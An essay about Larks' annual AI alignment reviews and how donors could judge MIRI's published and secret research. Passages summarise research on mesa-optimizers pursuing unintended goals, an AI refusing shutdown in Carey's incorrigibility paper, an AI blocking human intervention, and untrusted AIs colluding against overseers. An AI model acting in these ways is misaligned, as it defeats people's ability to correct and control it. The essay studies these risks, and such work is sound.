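# Larks' annual AI alignment reviews and the difficulty of judging MIRI's research

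## What the reviews were and how they judged an organisation

AI safety, also called AI alignment, is the study of how to build advanced artificial intelligence that serves human purposes and does not cause a catastrophe. In the mid-2010s a small number of charities and university institutes worked on the subject, and many of them depended on donations. Each December from 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks published a review of their research to help donors choose between them. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with money and time, and from 2017 also on LessWrong, a site with many of the same readers.

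All six reviews covered the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares led it in the years of the reviews. MIRI did much of the early work to persuade people that the problem was real, then turned mainly to research. It specialises in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how to reason correctly about agents, learning and decisions. Its researchers look for cases where the usual theory of a rational agent fails and try to fix it. One such case is self-reference. The usual theory puts the agent outside the world it reasons about, but a real AI system would be part of that world, and might have to predict other programs as capable as itself or design its own successor. Such work rarely has an immediate use, so an outsider has few ways to check whether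 it is any good.

Larks discloses only a little about himself in the posts. He has a background in institutional investment, and in 2018 he mentioned starting work at a new hedge fund. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI under its earlier name, and by 2018 he had donated to it for many years. He had also applied for a job at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford, and had friends at most of the organisations he reviewed. These ties might be expected to make him lenient towards MIRI, which is a reason to discount his early praise somewhat and to take his later doubts more seriously.

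In 2016 Larks complained that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, had assessed MIRI even though some Open Philanthropy staff lived with or dated people connected to the organisations they were judging. In 2019 he declined to assess two grantmakers, including Open Philanthropy, because of his own conflicts of interest. By 2021 he had many more conflicts, and another ethical obligation kept him from disclosing them all, so he told readers to assume that he might have a conflict over any organisation in that year's review. Readers can't tell whether he had one over MIRI, so his 2021 judgements deserve less weight than the earlier ones.

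### The six reviews

When Larks began his reviews, donors had very little information to help them choose between organisations. Open Philanthropy had published an assessment with many criticisms of MIRI and had granted MIRI $500,000, but had not compared it with other possible recipients. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, had explained why he gave to MIRI. It would have been improper for him to donate to FHI, his employer, so his choice did not show which of the two was better. Larks knew of nobody who had compared the organisations. He wrote for people who had already chosen AI risk as their cause, and did not try to compare it with other causes.

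| Review | Scope and changes |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Fourteen groups, some in only a few lines. Published papers were the main evidence. |
| December 2017 | Larks had less time because of his job. FHI asked him to leave it out. |
| December 2018 | More groups and wider reading. Larks added a comparison of financial reserves and a discussion of how to judge unpublished research. |
| December 2019 | Larks tagged papers by topic and added a section on funds that choose recipients on a donor's behalf. |
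| December 2020 | Larks added citation counts that other researchers had compiled, and began asking organisations which significant staff had joined or left. |
| December 2021 | A warning about conflicts of interest moved to the front. New organisations included Anthropic, an AI company, and the Alignment Research Center. |

The first review listed more than sixty references, and the lists were much longer from 2018. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a reader called summarising a whole year's research heroic, and thought it even harder to work out from the summaries where the field was going and where donors might give. That second task is the one that matters for MIRI, because advice based on an accurate summary of a paper can still be wrong.

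### From papers to a judgement

Larks compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates charities working mainly on global health, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. Both do research that each donor or investor would otherwise have to repeat. GiveWell can estimate the years of life that a donation adds, and an analyst can look at profits, but nobody can measure how far a theorem lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Larks admitted from the start that his reviews would need a lot of judgement.

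Larks began by reading what each organisation had produced over twelve months. Because he published in December, he shifted the window back by a month, so the 2021 review covered December 2020 to November 2021. He hoped that output did not vary too much from year to year. That assumption matters for a small group of mathematicians, who may produce one major result and then little for some time. Larks gave credit for a paper only once, and in 2017 he refused to recount a MIRI result that had helped win his endorsement the year before.

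He then asked whether each paper changed how one should think about the strategic situation or made progress on a problem that a very capable AI system would face. He also asked whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway, in which case a donation that funded it had achieved little. This test of irreplaceability favoured MIRI, because few others had any reason to work on its subject matter.

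Most of the papers had several authors, often from different institutions, so Larks had to divide the credit. In 2016 he assumed the first author had done most of the work. If an author belonged to both a university and a safety organisation, he credited the safety organisation. He conceded that one could object to giving an organisation less credit for papers with outside co-authors, since bringing in outsiders helps the field grow.

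He considered money only after that. If *Q* is the value of a year's output and *B* is the year's budget, the first quantity of interest is *Q*/*B*, the average return on a dollar. A group could therefore earn his support without writing the best papers of the year. For example, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that studies several kinds of disaster, spent about $117,000 in 2017, which Larks thought shockingly low for the amount it had published.

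But a donor needs to know what an extra donation will achieve, and the average may be a poor guide to that. Larks started from the average and then looked for reasons why an extra donation might achieve more or less. Open Philanthropy had assessed MIRI more directly by concentrating on papers by recent employees, since new money would presumably pay for more people like them. Larks thought this was probably a mistake. In his experience of companies, growth in a new division can hide decline in the main business. A charity might likewise hire productive newcomers while its founders got less done, and an assessor who read only the newcomers' papers would miss the founders' decline.

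From 2018 he also compared each organisation's reserves with its planned spending, to see how urgently it needed money. He never turned any of this into a score. In 2017 and 2018 he wrote that he had failed to reduce the choice of charity to a science and had weighed output against resources subjectively. *Q*/*B* describes how he reasoned, but readers can't use it to recompute his conclusions.

### Why papers, and why past results

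Larks concentrated on papers and gave little credit for outreach for two reasons. First, interest in AI safety had grown a great deal, but he could not tell which organisation deserved the credit, whereas a paper has its authors' names on it. Second, he believed that governments make technical policy in consultation with experts, so nothing useful would pass until leading machine-learning researchers agreed on the danger. He thought good technical work might persuade them but public campaigns for regulation might turn them into opponents, and he judged policy outreach to the general public to be "probably negative in expectation".

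A commenter on the 2016 review replied that this made sense only for someone who thought things were already going fairly well, and that anyone more pessimistic should accept riskier strategies, including trying to give a large part of the population a decent understanding of the problem. Larks' theory is open to dispute. His practical reason does not depend on that theory, but it has its own drawback, because work that doesn't produce a paper tends to be left out of the reviews. MIRI helped to run workshops that introduced mathematicians and computer scientists to AI risk, and some attendees later took jobs in the field. The workshops seemed very valuable to Larks, but he had no first-hand experience of them and could do little more than mention them.

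Larks preferred to judge an organisation by its past output, a preference that came from his work in investment. In 2019 he wrote that many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area looked above all for a brilliant person who understood the problem. He saw some merit in that, but feared that it rewarded good talkers and the funders' own friends. He added that even people with close personal knowledge of an organisation should rely more on its results.

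Larks accepted the objection that a new organisation has no results, and answered it by comparing charities to companies. People who know the founders fund a start-up, and the general public buys shares only once there are accounts to read. He thought well-informed backers should likewise fund a young charity until strangers could judge it. In 2016 he applied this to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell had just founded at Berkeley. It had more than $5 million in initial funding and no publications of its own yet, so Larks wished it luck and put off his judgement. He noted that waiting would be wrong if a group needed some minimum sum before it could hire the people it wanted. Money just short of that sum might achieve very little, so a weak first year would prove nothing.

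Larks relied mainly on public information for much the same reasons. He argued that inside information always favours the people one happens to know, and that readers cannot check it. This meant he missed a good deal of the field's discussion, which took place in private documents he had no access to. He also asked organisations for their budgets and reserves, and in 2017 he asked MIRI to name its main achievements of the year.

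### What the method needed, and where it was weak

All of this depends on an organisation publishing its research. If it does not, a donor knows its budget but cannot tell whether it has achieved nothing or has achieved a great deal and kept quiet about it. Larks met this problem in 2016 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had existed for some years but had no research on its website. The centre told him that several papers were in peer review and that it could not share them. He urged it to publish, with or without peer review, so that he could consider it for donations later. He wrote that unread research could not influence anyone much and that outsiders could not assess it. In November 2018, MIRI adopted nondisclosure by default and began to keep most of its results internal, so the standard Larks had applied to the centre two years earlier now counted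 against MIRI.

From 2018, Larks stated in his disclosures that, even for published work, he had not generally checked the proofs and trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. He called himself a non-expert and found essays on strategy much easier to evaluate than technical papers, though he thought the technical papers were much more valuable. MIRI's output was among the most mathematical in the field.

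Every year from 2016 to 2020, Larks also sent the organisations drafts of what he had written about them, so that they could correct errors or argue with him before publication. After publishing the 2018 review, he removed some language about the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative at its request. He also held back some criticism of his own accord. He believed that the field was producing a considerable amount of poor work and that ignoring it did real harm, but he disliked conflict and mostly followed the custom of saying nothing. A paper may be missing from the reviews because Larks thought it was bad or because he did not have time to read it.

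## Evidence from MIRI's published work

Larks praised MIRI's publications most strongly in his first review. He had less published work to judge in later reviews, because MIRI published fewer papers in 2017 and kept most of its results private from 2018.

### 2016 and 2017

The paper that impressed Larks most in 2016 was *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues. It deals with statements whose truth depends on logic alone but that nobody has had time to work out, such as a claim about a digit of pi that no computer has reached. Ordinary probability theory helps little here because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, an overview of its research, describes the result as an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves those probabilities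 over time.

The algorithm works like a financial market. Each statement has a security that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the price of the security is the statement's probability. Suppose the market kept pricing "the next digit is a 7" at 30 cents, when sevens turn up one time in ten. A trader who kept selling that security would collect 30 cents and pay out an average of 10 cents per sale, and could go on making money forever. Garrabrant and his colleagues required that no trader with limited computing power could exploit the market in this way. They proved that many desirable properties, some of which surprised Larks, follow from that condition. He valued the paper because it gave researchers a model of a reasoner that they could prove further results about long before anyone could build a practical version.

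He also admired Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The paper considers two programs that will each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. Critch showed that such programs can find the proof and cooperate even with limited computing power. Larks saw this as progress on how an agent can reason about another agent as powerful as itself. It also suggested a danger to him, because if people hoped to get useful work out of several untrustworthy AIs by playing them off against each other, the AIs might cooperate instead.

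Larks named five papers as the most valuable of 2016. Two were MIRI's, and MIRI shared the credit for a third, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, whose lead author, Jan Leike, was at the Australian National University. Larks was less enthusiastic about MIRI's other papers. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* put an older argument about AI's default behaviour into mathematics. He called it a "cute paper" but did not expect anyone to build on it. He admitted he had not really followed the maths of *Inductive Coherence*.

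In 2017 Larks wrote that outsiders would find MIRI harder to judge because it had published nothing like the previous year's "heavy-hitting paper". He almost certainly meant *Logical Induction*, though he did not name it there. Elsewhere in the same review, he said that *Logical Induction* was a significant part of why he had endorsed MIRI, and that it had impressed a reviewer for Open Philanthropy, which then gave MIRI a large grant.

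Larks thought several of the 2017 papers explained old ideas better. One was an easier version of *Logical Induction*, and two others, *Functional Decision Theory* and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, set out MIRI's established views on decision theory. He considered this useful but less impressive than inventing something new.

In a newer paper, Critch studied two people with different beliefs who want to share an AI. He asked how the AI should weigh their interests if no other arrangement could help one without hurting the other, and proved that it must give more and more weight to whoever's beliefs prove more accurate. Larks found this so odd that he took it as a reason to doubt the paper's assumptions. If his own beliefs were wrong, he would want the AI to use its better knowledge on his behalf, not start ignoring him. A commenter replied that the deal is a kind of bet. If Alice thinks a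 nearby star has more than ten planets and Bob thinks it has fewer, both will welcome an AI that serves whoever is right, because each expects to win. This explains why both would agree to the deal, but it does not resolve Larks' worry about what happens to the person who was wrong.

Larks also criticized Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which argued that an AI that learns what humans value might still refuse to shut down if it began with mistaken assumptions. Larks objected that the humans in the paper gave wrong commands less than 1% of the time, so the AI should have treated a shutdown command as strong evidence. Carey answered that the example was meant to show that a system can only learn about possibilities its starting assumptions allow. If it initially gives the truth a probability of zero, no evidence will raise it. Carey also conceded that he could have presented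 the argument better.

Specialists wrote these replies after publication, so a donor who read only the review would have missed them. Larks wrote that Vanessa Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, another approach to logical uncertainty, seemed impressive but that he didn't really understand it, so a donor could learn very little from his praise.

When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, it pointed him to posts on its research forum that posed and then solved a problem about agents that can form stable models of each other. He regarded the posts as work in progress and decided to wait for finished papers before reviewing them. He acknowledged that 2017 looked like a "down year" based on published papers alone, but that with the forum posts included, MIRI's research might even have been speeding up.

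### 2018 to 2021

All four MIRI items in the 2018 review were informal posts, and they mostly explained or defended ideas MIRI already held. Garrabrant and Abram Demski's *Embedded Agency* sets out the difficulties of reasoning about an agent that is part of its environment. Larks found it very intuitive, but thought it offered little new to people who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* explains some results about logical induction, in a way Larks called very accessible. *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, defends MIRI's indirect approach by analogy with rocketry. Larks enjoyed it but was not sure it would convince outsiders.

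The fourth item was a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano's proposal, amplification, starts with a weak AI that people can trust. Many copies of it work together on harder problems, a stronger AI is trained on their combined work, and the process repeats. Yudkowsky objected that most ways of combining AIs would not preserve their good behaviour, and that any loss would compound with each round. If each round kept 95% of the good behaviour, ten rounds would keep only about 60%. He also argued that some problems need a long chain of thought rather than more workers, and that the method would be far too slow because it needed so much human input. Larks found the exchange interesting but thought it could have been clearer.

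In 2019 he again had a substantial paper to review, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training an AI system is a search that repeatedly adjusts the system to get a better score on some objective. The paper points out that this search may produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. It calls such a system a mesa-optimizer. The system's goal need not be the one the programmers used for scoring. Suppose they train a program to leave mazes, and every exit in training has a green sign. The program may learn to look for green signs, and nobody will notice the difference until it enters a maze with a green sign somewhere else. Evolution is a natural example, since it selected humans for reproduction, but humans have many other aims.

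The programmers may therefore fail by scoring the system on the wrong thing, or by scoring it on the right thing and getting a system that pursues a different goal. Hubinger and his colleagues named these and other failures and described conditions that make a mesa-optimizer more likely, such as more varied training environments. Larks called the paper excellent, though necessarily theoretical. A donor could follow its main argument without being able to check a proof, so Larks' praise is easier to assess here than for *Logical Induction*.

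Larks was less sure about Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. A system that learns by trial and error may make a mistake it cannot undo. In Kosoy's algorithm a human sometimes steps in to prevent this, and Kosoy proved that its behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a fixed bound. Larks found the proof hard to follow and could not tell how tight the bound would be in practice. He added that the method offered no protection if the AI tried to stop the human from stepping in.

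For 2020 Larks chose three forum posts that he considered insightful. Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe AI, judging each on both kinds of failure and on whether it could compete with less cautious methods. Larks had not seen such a comparison before and thought Hubinger did a great job. Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* offered a mathematical way to describe one world from several points of view, each treating a different part of it as the agent. Larks thought its motivation was sensible. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* argued for looser rules for changing one's beliefs, partly because people can learn by thinking as well as by observing. Larks was undecided because Demski was comparing a complete theory, whose faults are easy to find, with a replacement that was still somewhat hypothetical.

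The 2021 review described one MIRI paper, Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, as excellent. The paper proposes a new way to infer from data which of two things came first. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the established approach, which represents causes as arrows between variables and looks for diagrams that fit the data. If there are only two variables and they are correlated, an arrow in either direction fits. Garrabrant starts with the set of all possible outcomes and looks for ways to factorise it. A factorisation is a group of questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one outcome, as a row and a column pick out one square of a chessboard.

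Suppose someone sends single digits, 0 or 1, down a noisy line. 80% of the digits are 1s, and the line flips 10% of them at random. An observer has the sent and received digits in two columns, A and B, but does not know which is which. The columns disagree in 10% of rows whether A holds a 1 or a 0, but in about 3% of rows where B holds a 1 and about 31% of rows where B holds a 0. Whether the columns disagree is therefore independent of the digit in A, but not of the digit in B. So "what is in A?" and "do the columns disagree?" are independent questions that together factorise the set of outcomes. The first question alone determines A, but determining B takes both. Under Garrabrant's definition, one variable comes before another if the factors that determine it are a subset of the factors that determine the other. A therefore comes before B, so A holds the digits as sent.

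The inference assumes that the independence is not a coincidence. Larks liked that the direction of time could be inferred from a relation between sets without first drawing a causal diagram. He wrote that this felt "a bit like cheating".

The other three MIRI items that year were two discussions and a prize. In one discussion, Yudkowsky explained his pessimism about the future and his hope of being ready to exploit unexpected good luck. He wanted a secret team of five good machine-learning researchers to try out ideas, and Larks asked whether MIRI wasn't already that team. In the other, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how suddenly AI would advance. Larks found it very interesting, though the two men struggled to identify where they disagreed. The prize, the Visible Thoughts Project, offered money for records of a role-playing game in which the person running it writes down every thought.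 Larks' entry on it breaks off mid-sentence, just as he is about to explain why MIRI wanted the records.

### The irreplaceability argument

MIRI did well on Larks' test of irreplaceability because he thought that few people outside MIRI would do this work, even among those worried about AI. This judgment did not depend on the quality of any one paper. In later reviews he explained that some safety problems will probably appear early and in mild form, for instance in self-driving cars, so companies will have to deal with them anyway. Most of the problems MIRI worked on did not seem to be like that. For the same reason, he had disliked MIRI's 2016 plan to do more machine-learning research, which mainstream researchers were better placed to do. He was glad to find in 2017 that the plan had changed less than he expected.

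But research that nobody else would do can still be useless. Let *V* be the value of some research if AI develops in a way that makes it relevant, *p* the chance that it does, and *r* the chance that someone else would have done the research anyway. A donor who funds the research can expect to achieve about *p* × *V* × (1 − *r*). If nobody else would do the work, *r* is zero, but *p* and *V* may still be small. With a *p* of 5% and an *r* of zero, the donor can expect 0.05*V*. Research of equal value with a *p* of 40% and an *r* of 70% gives 0.12*V*, more than twice as much, even though others would probably have done it.

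In 2016 Larks was more confident that FHI's research would be useful than that MIRI's would, because powerful AI might come from simply adding layers to neural networks, which could make MIRI's plan unworkable. He still leaned towards MIRI's work because he thought it was less replaceable, and more vital if MIRI was right. In 2017 he described the work as a long-shot bet on MIRI's particular view of the future. His argument is therefore only as strong as the case for that view, and the merits of individual papers do little to establish that the view is right.

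Other researchers may also neglect a subject because they have thought about it and expect little from it. In 2020 Larks reviewed a post in which Critch rated research areas for their value and, separately, for how neglected they were. Critch concluded that agent foundations was not very useful for preventing an existential catastrophe. This was a serious challenge because Critch had written MIRI papers that Larks admired. Larks called the analysis detailed and sophisticated and noted that he had always thought of the area as central, but he did not say whether he had changed his mind.

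The reviews also contain some signs that MIRI was not quite alone. In 2017 Larks noted a paper by Andrew MacFie on probabilities for logical statements that resembled much of MIRI's research, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* had authors from FHI and OpenAI. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also offers better evidence of usefulness than irreplaceability does, because researchers elsewhere had taken up its idea of mesa-optimizers within two years. In 2021 Larks praised work by researchers at FHI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on a way for an AI to imitate a teacher safely, and their accompanying post explained that the work addressed mesa-optimizers.

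### Signals from academia

Since Larks did not check proofs himself, donors could have learned a good deal from the opinion of academic experts. In 2019 he reviewed two critiques that philosophers had written of functional decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, which contains $1 million only if the predictor expected you to leave the open one. Causal decision theory considers only a choice's effects, and recommends taking both boxes because the money is already in place. Functional decision theory treats your choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also modelled, and recommends taking only the closed box.

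William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, replied with a harsher case. A nearly perfect predictor has left a note saying she expected you to take the right-hand box, and so put a bomb in the left-hand one. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, because a person who reliably chose it would almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thought this absurd. Larks thought the example took for granted what Newcomb's problem is supposed to settle, namely whether to treat the prediction as fixed. He also thought the complaint that the theory is too complicated for humans to apply was irrelevant to people designing an AI.

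The second critic, Wolfgang Schwarz, had refereed MIRI's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it. He argued that functional decision theory might be a special case of causal decision theory as some philosophers understand it, and that MIRI had attacked weak versions of the rival theories. Larks found most of Schwarz's objections to the theory itself unpersuasive. He counted it in MIRI's favour that both critics' main objections were, in his view, mistaken. But he accepted that they had shown MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they criticised, and he thought MIRI's secrecy had probably made its isolation worse.

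Larks' admission that MIRI misread its opponents deserves more weight than his judgement that two critics were unpersuasive. He had long supported MIRI, so he had reason to resist the admission, and his being unpersuaded by the critics is only weak evidence for MIRI's theory. MIRI suggested that Larks mention that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field, had accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The acceptance is a real answer to the charge of isolation, because it shows that MIRI could satisfy expert referees. But it concerned one paper, which MIRI had released before it adopted its new policy and in which Larks had found little that was new.

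Larks wrote in 2018 that peer review seemed extremely bad at dealing with the field's poor work. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, disagreed in a comment on the 2019 review. He argued that good journals reject bad or unoriginal papers, sort the rest by subject and improve them through revisions. He conceded that not all journals are good, but said he found significantly better work in peer-reviewed journals than outside them. Schwarz's referee report on functional decision theory supports Baum. Schwarz noticed that MIRI's paper did not engage properly with earlier work, and Larks, who knew the philosophical literature less well, came to agree.

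The 2020 review also included a cruder measure, a count of citations for 2016 to 2020 by two researchers, Riedel and Deibel. They ranked organisations separately for technical safety research and for "meta" work, which includes strategy and policy. Larks reported that MIRI came third in technical safety, behind the Center for Human-Compatible AI in second. He also listed OpenAI as third, without saying whether it had tied with MIRI.

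Even if the rank is right, it can't show whether MIRI was still doing well in 2020. The count covers five years, and *Logical Induction* had been collecting citations for most of them, so a high total could hide a later decline. A citation also doesn't show that the citing author found the work correct or useful. The rank does suggest that other researchers had read MIRI's papers, which matters because MIRI has a reputation for isolation.

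### The omission of infra-Bayesianism

After the 2021 review appeared, a commenter asked why neither it nor the previous review had mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped develop. Most theoretical work on learning assumes that the true environment is among the possibilities the learner considers, which is unrealistic for an agent in a world much larger than itself. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained that the theory was meant to analyse learning without that assumption.

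In *All of Larks's Comments + Replies*, Larks answered that he had not found Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism through any of his usual methods. He had not noticed it on any organisation's research page, no organisation he contacted had mentioned it, and its posts had not ranked high enough among the year's most popular on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. He agreed that the work seemed connected with MIRI and said he might add it if he had time. A reply then quoted MIRI's summary of 2020, which named Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* and Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year. Larks had reviewed only *Cartesian Frames*.

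## Judging research that MIRI kept private

### The policy and MIRI's reasons

MIRI announced nondisclosure by default in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), a post that several staff members wrote together and published under Soares' name. Under this policy, most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This was unusual in a field where researchers routinely posted their papers online. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme reaction yet, at a time when researchers were debating what to do about malicious uses of AI.

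The policy mattered most for a programme MIRI had begun in 2017, in which mathematicians and engineers wrote software to test their ideas. Its most ambitious aim was to find a new foundation for AI. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments. This works well, but people struggle to understand the systems it produces. MIRI wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand and direct. Soares did not expect the new method to be as fast or convenient as existing ones, and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in it.

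He called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, which students can now learn.

MIRI's strongest reason for secrecy was that nobody can predict what a better concept will lead to. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error might be. It makes calculations safer but no faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can sort pictures of cats from other pictures, though it cannot do this on its own.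 MIRI ought to publish its results as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but if they were like probability theory, publishing them might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Soares thought it could take years to find out which they were, and MIRI could not take back a result once it was public.

Soares considered the objection that powerful AI might be very near. In that case MIRI's ideas would have no time to affect how companies built it, and publishing them would do little harm. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how near it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if little time was left.

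He also argued that openness made the research itself worse. Researchers who feared an idea might be dangerous tended to shy away from it before they had thought it through. MIRI had tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew nothing would get out soon, and researchers reported thinking more freely there. Under the new policy they could have the idea first and worry about publication later. This is a good argument even if most of the ideas turn out to be harmless. The evidence for it is fairly weak, though, because researchers reported how freely they thought, not how much they discovered.

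Finally, Soares thought that outsiders would lose little. Machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, and he often met people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood their purpose. He compared MIRI's current work to the laboratory notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. An idea that nobody can use poses little danger, so this argument is consistent with the fear of helping to build dangerous AI only if an idea can be useless to outsiders now and influential years later, as Soares believed.

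Soares admitted that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and would help other safety researchers less. It would also have trouble raising money, because donors would find it harder to know whether its work was worth supporting. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and it thought it could now accept them partly because money had become less of a constraint. The prediction about donors came true. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors had objected to the policy or had said they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities.

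### Larks' dilemma

Larks found the policy "very awkward to deal with". About a year earlier, he had understood that MIRI would add some secret research to its existing programmes, not make nearly all of its work secret.

Larks took the case for secrecy seriously. If donors fund only research they can read, researchers have a financial reason to reveal infohazards or avoid risky subjects. He compared this to business, where people no longer put anything sensitive in an email. He thought MIRI was in just the situation where one would expect to need extreme secrecy. If saving the world required secret research, someone would have to do it, and he could not name anyone clearly better suited than MIRI.

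But he did not think donors could give people money just because they said they were doing good things. A donor who accepts "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret" will sooner or later pay a charlatan. Larks listed three other explanations for MIRI's silence. It might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, its researchers might enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. In 2019 he added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested they at least believed their work was important. That makes deliberate fraud less likely but does little to rule out self-deception. As Larks noted, talented teams have often spent years in isolation on work that turned out to be pointless.

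Donors could not judge MIRI's secret research by its silence, since MIRI would now publish little whether the work went well or badly. A donor who thought there was a 30% chance that the research was valuable should still put it at about 30% after a year without papers. Larks therefore had no grounds to conclude that the work was bad, and he did not claim that it was. His argument was about what donors should reward. If they funded secret work because it might be valuable, other groups with nothing to show could claim to have secrets too.

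Larks also worried that if MIRI hid its best work, AI safety would look unproductive to talented people deciding whether to join the field. Soares had said little about this problem. He had mentioned MIRI's own recruitment and the help it gave to existing researchers, but neither covers people who never enter the field.

Soares' answer to several of these worries was that MIRI could always publish later. That option is of little use unless someone is responsible for going back to check, and Larks knew of a case that casts some doubt on it. In 2010 MIRI had decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as he knew, it had never come out, and he wondered whether MIRI had forgotten about it.

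### Substitutes for reading the research

Larks considered several ways for a donor to trust work they could not read. One was to have the work done by "impeccably deontologically moral people", meaning people who keep to rules such as honesty even when breaking them seems likely to do more good. Researchers who believe they are saving the world might otherwise think it right to mislead a donor to get the money they need. Larks did not think MIRI's staff met this standard. He did not mean this as a particular criticism of MIRI, since he would say the same of many other organisations.

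Even if MIRI's researchers were perfectly honest, a donor would have learned only part of what they needed to know. Honest researchers would not hide wrongdoing and would admit it if they had found nothing, but they could still be wrong about the value of their work.

Larks also asked whether donors could rely on MIRI's employees to leak news of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous results to themselves, but he dropped the question from the 2019 review. Such leaks would help only against wrongdoing. An employee who believes in a useless project has nothing to report, and one who stops believing in it will probably leave. Outsiders can see departures, but people leave jobs for many reasons.

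MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 a great year in which its research had "continued apace". In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 programme but disappointment with the concrete results. Larks gave these reports little weight because he believed that differences in how organisations describe their own progress mostly reflect how optimistic or pushy they are.

That is a good reason not to compare MIRI's account of itself with another charity's, but a weaker reason to ignore a change in MIRI's account from one year to the next, since an organisation's temperament probably changes slowly. MIRI also had a motive to exaggerate its progress, so an admission of disappointment was more informative than a boast would have been. Larks was right to be wary of self-assessment in general, but he set aside one of the few useful signals available, and it proved accurate a year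 later.

The most promising substitute was for large donors to read the secret work and confirm that it deserved support. MIRI could then ask small donors to rely on the large donors' judgement, or decide that it did not need small donors. Larks did not know whether MIRI was already doing this.

### Whether Open Philanthropy vouched for MIRI

Open Philanthropy's support came to $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60% of its expected budgets. A small donor might reasonably have assumed that Open Philanthropy would not pay for most of MIRI's work without looking at it.

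The last grant before the new policy is an example of expert vouching, though for a paper that anyone could read. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had reviewed *Logical Induction* favourably. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, and it concluded only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

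MIRI received two more grants from Open Philanthropy after it adopted the policy. The first came in February 2019 and grew to $2,652,500 after an addition in November. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant of $7,703,750, the largest MIRI had received by then. Neither explanation mentions anyone reading MIRI's private research.

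Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. Members read materials that the organisations submitted, met to discuss them, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to set the final amounts. If one of five members had wanted to give an organisation $5 million and the others $1 million each, it would have received $1.8 million. A proposal from a member who had studied secret results would have counted the same as any other, and a donor who saw only the final amount could not have told which members had studied such results.

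Open Philanthropy also warned against reading too much into its grants. It believed individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated, and it had set up the committee partly because it struggled to understand its larger grantees well enough to oversee them properly.

MIRI may have shown the committee some private work, since Open Philanthropy did not list the materials it received. But Open Philanthropy never said publicly that it had read the secret programme's work and thought it was good, which is what vouching requires. Its grants show that well-informed people still thought MIRI worth funding. For a small donor this is some evidence in MIRI's favour, but most of it comes from published work that Larks had already read.

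### The failure of the 2017 programme

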